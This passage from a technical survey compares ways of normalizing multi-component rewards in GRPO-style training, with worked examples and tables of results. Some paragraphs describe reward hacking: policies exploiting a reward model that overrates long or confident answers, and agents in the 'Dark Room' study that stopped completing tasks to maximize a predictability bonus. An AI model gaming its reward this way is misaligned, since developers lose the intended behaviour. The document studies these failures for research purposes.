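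If two responses to the same prompt differ only in their score on one component, that component's effective weight is the difference between their advantages divided by the difference between those scores. If the code divides the centred totals by s, a component with nominal weight w has an effective weight of w/s.

### The running example under four schemes

Subtracting the group mean leaves scores of (+0.7, +0.3, −0.3, −0.7) for the maths responses and (+0.2, −0.2, +0.2, −0.2) for the chat responses. Hugging Face's code computes standard deviations with the divisor G − 1, which gives √(1.16/3) = 0.62 for maths and √(0.16/3) = 0.23 for chat. The standard deviation of all eight totals is 0.51. The last row of the table shows the result of normalizing correctness and quality separately within the group and then adding them.

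| Scheme | Maths advantages | Chat advantages | Effective weight of quality, maths / chat | Root mean square advantage, maths / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | +0.70, +0.30, −0.30, −0.70 | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| Batch standard deviation | +1.37, +0.59, −0.59, −1.37 | +0.39, −0.39, +0.39, −0.39 | 1.96 / 1.96 | 1.06 / 0.39 |
| Group standard deviation | +1.13, +0.48, −0.48, −1.13 | +0.87, −0.87, +0.87, −0.87 | 1.61 / 4.33 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
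| Each component first | +1.73, 0, 0, −1.73 | +0.87, −0.87, +0.87, −0.87 | 4.33 / 4.33 | 1.22 / 0.87 |

The original GRPO rule divides by the group standard deviation, which gives both prompts updates of similar size but makes quality count 2.7 times as much on chat as on maths. Response 1 has a quality score 0.4 higher than response 2 on both prompts, which after this division puts it ahead by 0.64 on maths and 1.73 on chat. The policy therefore gets its strongest push toward quality on the prompts that have no correctness check. If the reward model overrates long or confident answers, chat prompts will teach the policy to exploit that, and this could affect the maths solutions too, because the same parameters produce them.

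If all advantages are divided by one batch standard deviation, or not divided at all, quality has the same effective weight on both prompts. The maths advantages are then on average 2.5 times as large as the chat advantages in absolute value, because correctness adds to them. This can be appropriate, since more reward is at stake on the maths prompt and a run that maximizes the expected total should respond to that. A common divisor changes only the step size, and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel that change because they scale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. A divisor that differs between prompts changes the objective, and these optimizers can't cancel a factor that differs between two sources in the same batch.

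Normalizing each component first also gives quality the same weight on both prompts, and it leaves maths with √2 times the root-mean-square advantage of chat. But it changes the relative weight of the two scores on the maths prompt. The developer gave each a weight of 1, and their effective weights are now 1.73 for correctness and 4.33 for quality. As a result, response 2, which is correct but badly written, gets the same advantage of zero as response 3, which is wrong but well written. In the original totals, response 2 was ahead by 0.6.

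Because each group's totals are divided by their standard deviation, lowering the weight of quality to protect correctness reduces quality's influence on maths but not on chat. Suppose the developer cuts the weight from 1 to 0.1. On maths, the effective weight of quality falls from 1.61 to 0.17. On chat, the totals and their standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the advantages don't change. Quality then weighs 25 times as much on chat as on maths.

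### More components, and components that move together

Suppose a fully scored source has K uncorrelated components, each with standard deviation s, and a partially scored source has only one of them. Variances of uncorrelated scores add, so the fully scored totals have standard deviation s√K. Dividing by the group standard deviation gives both sources advantages of the same size, but the shared component then weighs √K times as much on the partially scored source. With a common divisor, the shared component weighs the same on both, but the fully scored source's advantages are √K times as large. They are also √K times as large if each component is normalized before adding them up. With five components, √K is about 2.2.

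Correlation changes these factors. After each component has been normalized, a sum of K components with an average pairwise correlation of ρ has a spread of

$$\sqrt{K\,\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)}$$

When two components are each normalized to unit variance and then added, the standard deviation of their sum depends on their correlation ρ. It is 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.73 at ρ = 0.5, and 1 at ρ = −0.5. A fully scored source whose components are negatively correlated may therefore get no larger updates than a source with a single score.

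Real components also differ in spread. With group standard deviations, the effective weight of quality on chat exceeds its weight on maths by the factor

$$\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_q}\right)^2+2\rho\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_q}}$$

where σ_c and σ_q are the standard deviations of correctness and quality, including their nominal weights, and σ_q is the same on both prompts. The running example has a ratio of 2.5 and no correlation, which gives √7.25 = 2.7.

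This factor changes during training. In a large group with a share p of correct answers, σ_c is √(p(1 − p)). If σ_q stays at 0.2, the factor is 2.7 when half the answers are correct, 1.8 at 90% and 1.1 at 99%. When the policy always or never solves a problem, correctness doesn't vary and the maths prompt behaves like a chat prompt. A logged reward weight of 1 can therefore correspond to quite different effective weights on different prompts.

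### The case against dividing by the standard deviation

The best-known objection to dividing by the group standard deviation comes from runs with only a correctness score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the standard deviation is low for questions the policy answers correctly almost always or almost never, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning code more often normalizes over a whole batch, so that every question has the same divisor. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

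Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of the effect. If k of G responses are correct, the GRPO update from that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where the bracket is the difference between the average gradient directions of the correct and the incorrect responses. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. With eight responses, σ is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 when only one response is correct. For the same bracket, the harder prompt contributes 66% as much as the even one under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, the division raises the share of the gradient that comes from extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

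A developer may want more weight on hard prompts. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled. "Bias" here means a departure from the gradient of average accuracy, which does not necessarily make the model worse. However, normalization also adds noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the normalized gradient that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. *SeeUPO* (2026) argues that a divisor that varies between prompts breaks the usual convergence guarantees.

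A missing component lowers the standard deviation of the scores, as a very easy problem or a very hard one does, and dividing by this smaller number gives the remaining components more weight. This extension to partially scored data is a derivation, as the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues used correctness alone. Their method removed GRPO's division by response length as well as its division by the standard deviation, so its result of 43.3% on the AIME 2024 competition with a 7B model is weak evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone.

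Hugging Face warns in the TRL documentation that without the division, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw reward scale and the composition of the batch. If a reward model's scores range from −10 to 10 and a verifier's from 0 to 1, the unscaled advantages will reflect that difference, so calibrating the scorers, the subject of the next section, becomes more important.

### GDPO: normalizing each component separately

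Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the component-first scheme for runs with several rewards. For each response i it computes

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{group}}(r_k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

The second step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components, and some runs without it failed to converge. In the running example, it divides every advantage in the batch by 1.13. The maths advantages become (+1.53, 0, 0, −1.53) and the chat advantages become ±0.76. The ratio between the two sources is still √2 because both are divided by the same number.

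The paper is motivated by the fact that GRPO maps different combinations of scores to the same advantages. With two responses and two scores that are each 0 or 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 when the total scores are 0 and 1. It gives the same advantages when the better response succeeds on both scores and the totals are 0 and 2. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, with ±0.5 and ±1, but Liu, Dong and colleagues show that for larger groups this produces far fewer distinct advantages than GDPO does.

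*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to continuous scores. With the other responses held fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on the total of its scores, while under GDPO it also depends on how that total is divided among them.

The number of distinct advantages is a doubtful measure of quality because GDPO also creates ties. Responses 2 and 3 to the maths prompt have different advantages under GRPO but the same advantage under GDPO. The GDPO paper also gives an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1. It states that GDPO would give these responses nonzero advantages, but the two components are exact opposites after normalization and cancel, leaving all three advantages at zero. GDPO replaces one weighted sum with another whose weights depend on the spread of each component's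 scores in the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes much the same criticism, calling GDPO a form of implicit reward weighting that remains open to conflicts between objectives.

The experiments are better evidence than the counting argument. They cover calling software tools, scored on correctness and format; maths, scored on correctness and staying within 4,000 tokens; and programming, scored on passed tests, length and freedom from bugs.

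| Task and model | Measures | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy / correct format | 17.9 / 4.7 | 30.2 / 76.3 | 32.8 / 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy / correct format | 31.9 / 58.4 | 39.2 / 81.6 | 40.9 / 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy / over the limit | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy / over the limit | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
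| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy / over the limit | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed / programs with bugs | 47.3 / 29.7 | 65.6 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 2.5 |

GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all fifteen comparisons, which covered three models and five maths tests. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the claim that it consistently outperforms GRPO is better supported for response length than for accuracy. The gain is clearest on the smallest model, where accuracy under GRPO began to decline after about 400 steps.

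Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested GRPO on the tool-calling task without dividing by the standard deviation. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO, and 0% of its responses were correctly formatted, averaged over five runs. This may be because correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so groups with large differences in correctness dominated the unscaled updates. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose responses differ mainly in format. If this explanation is right, removing the division gives a shared component the same weight across sources but can leave a component with a narrow range too weak to learn from. The paper doesn't test the explanation, and the runs used settings tuned for ordinary GRPO.

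None of these experiments included a partially scored source, and neither did those in *BalCapRL*, which computes three scores for every image caption: precision, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality. Ye, Saveris and colleagues report that separate normalization improved on GRPO, but their main gains, such as 7.5 points on a caption benchmark for a 3B model, came from combining it with new rewards and a length rule. GDPO's formula implies how it divides learning between a maths source and a chat source, but these papers don't include measurements of that division.

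### Giving correctness priority

Equal weight per standard deviation is a poor default when one component matters more than the others. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights components by their variances and aims to make them all contribute evenly, because ordinary GRPO can optimize one objective to the detriment of the rest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons that includes its project's run logs, reaches the opposite conclusion. Four runs with variants of per-component normalization either failed or learned nothing, and none beat a baseline in which correctness gated the other rewards. The book attributes this to normalization diluting the correctness signal. The runs are weak evidence against the method, since one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory, but the book's explanation is consistent with the tie between responses 2 and 3.

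A developer can restore the priority with weights, which GDPO applies after normalization. In the running example, doubling the weight of correctness gives response 2 an advantage of +0.87 and response 3 an advantage of −0.87 before the batch step. Weights worked less well in the length experiments of Liu, Dong and colleagues. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses, because a short response is much easier to produce than a correct one.

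Giving a response the length score only if it was also correct raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO. This conditional reward also raised the share of overlong responses, to 12.3% under GDPO and 29.2% under GRPO.

Partially scored data cause a problem that didn't arise in the experiments. If quality counts only when correctness is 1, the rule can't be applied directly to chat requests, because they have no correctness score. Treating the missing score as 0 removes quality, which is the only signal chat has. Treating it as 1 means quality always counts for chat but counts for maths only when the answer is correct. The second choice seems more sensible, but it brings back the imbalance in which responses earn reward for style most easily where nobody can check the answer.

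### CorrGRPO: the spread as a sum of covariances

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, looked more closely at the number by which GRPO divides. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its components:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_l \sigma_l^2+2\sum_{l<m}\sigma_l\,\sigma_m\,\rho_{lm}$$

GRPO shrinks the advantages when components rise and fall together, which increases the variance, and enlarges them when components conflict, which reduces it. The paper describes this adjustment as useful because two scores that measure nearly the same thing shouldn't count twice. But components with a wide range control the adjustment. In the paper's example, with four responses and three components, one component accounts for 91% of the sum, although it is almost uncorrelated with the other two. In the running example, correctness accounts for 0.333 of the maths variance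 of 0.387, or 86%.

CorrGRPO leaves the centred total as it is and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}}$$

Each component that varies adds 1 to the sum, whatever its scale. Constant components add nothing, so a score missing for a whole prompt has no effect on the denominator, even if the code has filled it with a constant. In the running example, the denominators are √2 for maths and 1 for chat. This gives quality an effective weight of 0.71 on maths and 1 on chat, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 2.7 under GRPO. The root-mean-square advantage is 1.9 times as large on maths as on chat. CorrGRPO thus lies between dividing by the group's spread and not dividing at all. It rescales all advantages within a group by the same factor, so unlike GDPO it can't change the relative weight of correctness and quality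 on the maths prompt.

The coding experiments combined seven scores, including scores for valid syntax, passing all tests, and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

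GDPO shows no advantage over GRPO on the three smaller models, which weakens the case that separate normalization is better in general. CorrGRPO's lead may also be smaller with other training recipes. On the 7B model, adding CorrGRPO to CISPO, a method that limits updates differently, raised the average from 50.30 to 51.56, and adding it to DAPO raised it from 50.68 to 50.92. Replacing GDPO's final batch divisor with CorrGRPO's lowered the average from 48.88 to 48.21.

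Results on tool-using agents varied more. One score measured whether the agent completed the user's task, and another whether it resisted malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. A combined accuracy measure on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for training, rose from 60.1% with GRPO to 89.6% with CorrGRPO for a 3B model, but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8B model. These experiments didn't include GDPO. As in the GDPO experiments, every training example had all the scores, so the ratio of 1.4 between chat and maths is calculated from the formula rather than measured.

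### Scores that hardly vary

A component that gives every response the same score is harmless, but one with tiny differences may not be, because normalization magnifies them. Suppose the four chat responses have quality scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.500. The difference could easily be noise in the reward model. TRL adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the advantages still come out at ±0.74, nearly as large as the ±0.87 for real differences of 0.4.

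On the maths prompt, the same noise in quality would contribute less than 0.001 to each advantage under GRPO, because correctness keeps the spread of the totals large. Partially scored sources are more exposed to this problem because they have fewer components that could vary. GDPO exposes the fully scored source too. On maths, the noise in quality would contribute ±0.74, almost as much as correctness.

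GDPO gives rare failures a similar boost. If one of sixteen responses breaks the format, the format score has a standard deviation of 0.25 and an effective weight of 4. Correctness, split eight to eight, has a weight of 1.9. Before the batch step, a correct response with the format error would get +0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78, while a wrong but well-formatted response would get −0.72.

Summing before normalizing has a similar problem when components conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that negative covariance between components can push the shared denominator toward zero. Suppose four responses score (1, 1, 0, 0) for correctness and (0, 0, 1, 0.9) for brevity. The totals are (1, 1, 1, 0.9), which GRPO turns into advantages of (+0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5). The 0.1 difference in brevity between the last two responses, the smallest difference in the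 group, produces the largest advantage in magnitude. GDPO gives all four responses advantages between −0.09 and +0.09 before the batch step, because the two normalized scores nearly cancel.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a common reward design that deliberately creates tiny score differences. The reward shrinks slightly with every reasoning token, so longer correct answers score a little less than shorter ones. When every answer in a group is correct, the scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these small differences into full-size advantages. Training effort then goes into shortening answers to problems the policy already solves. The paper's remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

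*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence of the damage. Wang trained language models as agents, mainly in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At every step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and received a small reward, with coefficient λ = 0.1, each time its predictions became more accurate. These rewards could add at most 0.1 over a whole episode, or 1% of the reward for success.

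In a group where every attempt fails, the task reward is the same constant C for all. Leaving aside a small penalty for invalid actions, attempt i has the return C + λs_i, where s_i is its accumulated prediction score, and the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda\,(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\,\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Normalization cancels the coefficient λ on the prediction reward. Wang tested this with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend. They could be this large because the code normalized over all the steps in a group, up to 200 values. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The policies learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict, so their prediction accuracy approached 100% while they stopped completing tasks. Eleven runs with models from 1.7B to 8B kept both the prediction reward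 and the division by the standard deviation, and all of them collapsed. Removing only the division brought success back to the level of the baseline without the prediction reward.

A chat request resembles a group of failed attempts because correctness doesn't vary in either, so another component supplies the whole spread and normalization cancels that component's weight. On chat that component is quality, which is usually a real goal, whereas in the failed group it was predictability, which was only an aid to learning. But any small auxiliary score that applies to every source, such as a length penalty, could dominate partially scored prompts in the same way whenever the reward model rates their responses about equally.

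Whether GDPO would prevent this depends on where the developer puts the coefficient. If a reward function multiplies its output by 0.01, GDPO's normalization of that component cancels the factor, just as GRPO's does. If the developer passes 0.01 as a reward weight, GDPO applies it after normalization, so it still scales the component's contribution. TRL's "normalize_then_sum" setting also applies its weights after normalization, so moving a coefficient from the reward function to the configuration can change a run greatly.

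### Normalizing over the responses that have a score

Each reward can also be normalized over only the responses that have a score for it, as in TRL's "normalize_then_sum" setting. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to improve analog circuits, is a rare example in which scores are actually missing. Each action is either valid or invalid, and a performance score exists only if the circuit simulator returns enough measurements. *SLIC* normalizes validity over the whole group and performance over only the measured candidates. A set with fewer than two members or no variation in its scores contributes zero.

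Suppose three of four candidates are valid, with performance scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the simulator returns nothing for the invalid one. The validity advantages are (+0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5) and the performance advantages are (+1, 0, −1, none). With equal weights, they sum to (+1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5). The missing measurement doesn't count as poor performance, but the invalid candidate still ranks last because validity is a separate score. If performance were the only score, filling the gap with a neutral advantage of 0 would rank the invalid candidate above the weakest valid one.

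## Putting different scorers on one scale

Every score in the running example lies between 0 and 1, but real scorers use different ranges. A verifier returns 0 or 1, a reward model returns numbers without fixed limits, and metrics that compare a text with a reference return fractions between 0 and 1. Dividing by each group's spread removes these differences in scale when a prompt uses only one scorer. When the code adds scores from different scorers, or leaves out that division, each scorer's scale determines how much it counts.

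### Why equal numbers can mean different things

A reward model's units come from its training. Developers usually show it two responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred (y₊) and one that they rejected (y₋), and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a poem that scores 12 isn't necessarily as good as a recipe that scores 12. Within a prompt, a gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. But these probabilities don't determine how many reward-model points a correct answer is worth, so the developer has to decide.

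In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a threshold could convert reward-model scores into a rule-based verifier's 0 or 1, using 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check by rule. Counting scores of at least 1 as correct accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 lowered these rates to 62.4% and 18.1%. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A 1 from the verifier was therefore much stronger evidence of correctness than a high reward-model score, but a 0 was fairly weak evidence of an error.

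Scores on the same range can still mean different things. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a language model as a verifier and turns the probability of its verdict into a soft score between 0 and 1, to match the usual binary scale. A soft score of 0.5 means the verifier is undecided, while an F1 score of 0.5, on a task that asks for a list of items, means the response found roughly half of what it should have. A score's meaning also depends on how difficult the dataset is. In *MedGRPO* (2025), which trains a model on medical videos, the starting model's median score for the same localization task is about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, so a score of 0.3 is poor on the first and good on the second.

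### Divisors, standardization and squashing

Suppose the reward model gives the four chat responses raw scores of 12, 4, 12 and 4, and the chat scores across the whole batch have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The table shows four ways of treating these scores. The last column shows the gap between a good and a bad response after the policy improves and every raw score rises by 12.

| Treatment | Formula | Scores for 12 and 4 | Gap | Gap after the rise |
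|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 12 and 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed divisor | r / 20 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Standardization over the batch | (r − mean) / std | +1 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Squashing | σ((r − 8) / 4) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

If a correct answer earns 1, a good style is worth eight correct answers without any treatment and two after standardization.

A fixed divisor is the easiest to interpret. Dividing the reward-model score by 20, as a maths-and-chat study in the next section does, makes a correct answer count as much as 20 reward-model points. *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* (2025) sets its scaling factors automatically, using each score's average on validation problems at the start of training. Without scaling, one score could dominate regardless of the weights the developer chose. The paper used GRPO to train a small model on logic puzzles, rewarding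 both solutions and a sensible order of steps, and the best mixture gave the order only 1% of the weight. Averages are a doubtful basis for a divisor, though, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a score's influence depends on how much it varies. Scores that range from 99 to 101 and scores that range from 0 to 200 can both average 100, but if both are divided by the same number, the first have a hundredth of the influence of the second.

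Standardization avoids this problem because it divides by the spread. The code has to compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each scorer. Otherwise the reward model's wide range also determines the divisor for the verifier, and the ratio between their spreads stays the same.

Squashing limits how much a response can gain from an extreme score. This protects against a policy that exploits the reward model, but it also reduces the reward for real improvements, as the last column shows. *MedGRPO* uses a separate logistic curve for each dataset and task, centred on the starting model's median, so that median performance always gets a reward of 0.5. *MedGRPO* calls this "median fairness" and argues that it removes bias from the updates. Under GRPO, the common value of 0.5 has no effect by itself, because subtracting the group mean removes it. The slope of the curve still affects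 the updates because it determines the gaps between responses' rewards. If the code also divides by the group's standard deviation, most of that effect disappears when the responses have similar scores.

Comparing responses with each other avoids the need for raw scores. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt on one criterion. A response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so if the judge ranks four responses consistently, they score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This puts every prompt on the same scale, but the scores no longer show how much the responses differed.

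A developer can also avoid converting scores by using one scorer for everything. In some of their mixed runs, Yin and colleagues used the reward model to score both the maths half and the chat half. This puts all the scores in the same units, but the training loss above still doesn't make their levels comparable between prompts.

### Llama 2's combined reward

Meta dealt with an early version of this problem in *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The code chose one of the two scores instead of adding them:

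$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\tilde R_c = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The logit undoes the squashing that put the scores between 0 and 1, and it stretches differences near the ends of that range. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, while moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41. Meta found that whitening, another name for standardization, made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty, whose relative strength would otherwise depend on the reward model's units.

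Because the rule selects one score, it never has to fill in a missing one. But it treats equal scores from the two models as equally good, so near the threshold a very unhelpful reply can earn a higher reward by becoming slightly less safe. For example, if a reply to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.16, its reward is 0.05. If its safety score falls to 0.14, its reward rises to 0.14.

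Meta also compared its reward models' scores with human ratings. Three annotators rated answers to helpfulness and safety prompts on a seven-point scale, and the models' scores agreed well with their ratings overall. Such a comparison can show whether a 0.8 from one scorer represents the same quality as a 0.8 from another, which a rescaling formula alone can't.

### HERO: reward-model scores inside verifier bands

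Tao and colleagues designed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) to use a reward model without letting it overrule the verifier. It splits the responses to a prompt by the verifier's verdict and rescales the reward-model scores r within each part:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier returns 0} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the verifier returns 1} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{r - \min r}{\max r - \min r + \epsilon}$$

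The minimum and maximum cover only responses with the same verdict, and ε prevents division by zero. Both α and β are 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1 for the others. With the 0.05 setting, the four maths responses in the running example score 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. Every accepted answer ranks above every rejected one, and quality determines the order among answers with the same verdict.

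The experiments compared HERO with the reward model alone and the verifier alone. Each training set contained 2,000 easily checked maths problems, 2,000 hard-to-check ones, or 1,000 of each. Each cell gives two average scores, the first on four easily checked test sets and the second on two hard-to-check ones.

| Model and training data | Reward model | Verifier | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
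| Qwen3-4B-Base, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easily checked | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, leading the better of the other two by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Much of the gain seems to come from grading the rejected answers. Spreading out only their scores gave 61.4 on the easily checked tests and 68.4 on the hard-to-check ones, versus 59.4 and 62.2 without that spread. When all the answers to a problem are wrong, a verifier alone scores them the same, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

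The hard-to-check problems are a poor proxy for chat requests. All of them had reference answers, and the team picked them because a generated solution had failed the verifier, which also happens when a solution is wrong. The verifier still returned a verdict for every response. Chat responses have no verdict, so HERO's formula doesn't assign them to a band. Placing them all in the lower band would confine their scores to between −0.05 and 0.05, while maths scores range from −0.05 to 1.05. Chat would then have almost no influence unless the advantage calculation divides by the group's spread, which cancels the width of the band and gives chat full-size advantages.

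The cancellation that affected Wang's prediction reward also affects maths problems that the policy always gets wrong. HERO stretches even tiny differences between the reward-model scores to the full width of the lower band, and the division then turns them into full-size advantages. A narrow band therefore limits the reward model's influence only on problems where the verdicts differ.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this raised the score from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easily checked tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-check tests. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this weight too, so the weight can affect training only if the code omits that division or applies the weight afterwards. The 3.8-point gain on HardVerify-Math is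 uncertain because the test has only 250 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly three points.

### What happened when the scores were simply added

Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the verifier's and the reward model's scores, training Qwen3-4B-Base on the easily checked problems.

| Reward | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
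| Sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

According to the paper, naive addition often destabilizes training. These final scores show a milder problem. With equal weights, the sum did about as well as the verifier alone, so the reward model added almost nothing. The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward-model scores. If those scores vary by 10 points within a group, correctness has a tenth of the reward model's influence at a verifier weight of 0.5, and only roughly equal influence at 0.9.

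*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) reports severe instability from similarly combining a discrete score for an agent's final result with continuous scores for its steps. Its remedy is to copy the final score to every step and then centre the combined signal. Like HERO, this method ties the continuous scores to the outcome instead of weighting them independently.

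### Normalizing advantages within each source

The methods so far rescale scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTRL*, rescaled the advantages, which requires no knowledge of how each scorer works. They trained agents on five tasks: household chores in a text world, databases, knowledge graphs, operating systems and web shopping. For each task i, the code collects the advantages of all tokens in the batch and computes

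$$\tilde A = \frac{\hat A - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those token advantages. Removing this step from a 14B model's training lowered its average success rate from 65.0% to 59.4%. Performance fell on every task, most of all on knowledge graphs (from 67.7% to 54.7%) and least on databases (from 64.0% to 62.6%). Without the step, the policy learned the tasks at different rates.

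Because the rule counts tokens, it pushes average responses up when failures are long. Suppose a successful response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a failed one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1. The token mean is −0.5, so the rescaled advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. A response of average quality, with an original advantage of 0, would get +0.58.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) also normalizes each task separately to avoid the offsets that a shared batch mean causes. The paper applies this step to every method it compares, so its results don't show how much the step helps.

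### GoLongRL: scale differences between metrics

In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine long-document tasks, each with its own metric. The metrics include exact match, F1, a ranking score and ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the response. They accept the case against dividing by the group's standard deviation, but argue that removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, lets differences between the metrics affect training, so tasks with widely varying scores can dominate.

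Their solution divides by a number that all prompts of a task share:

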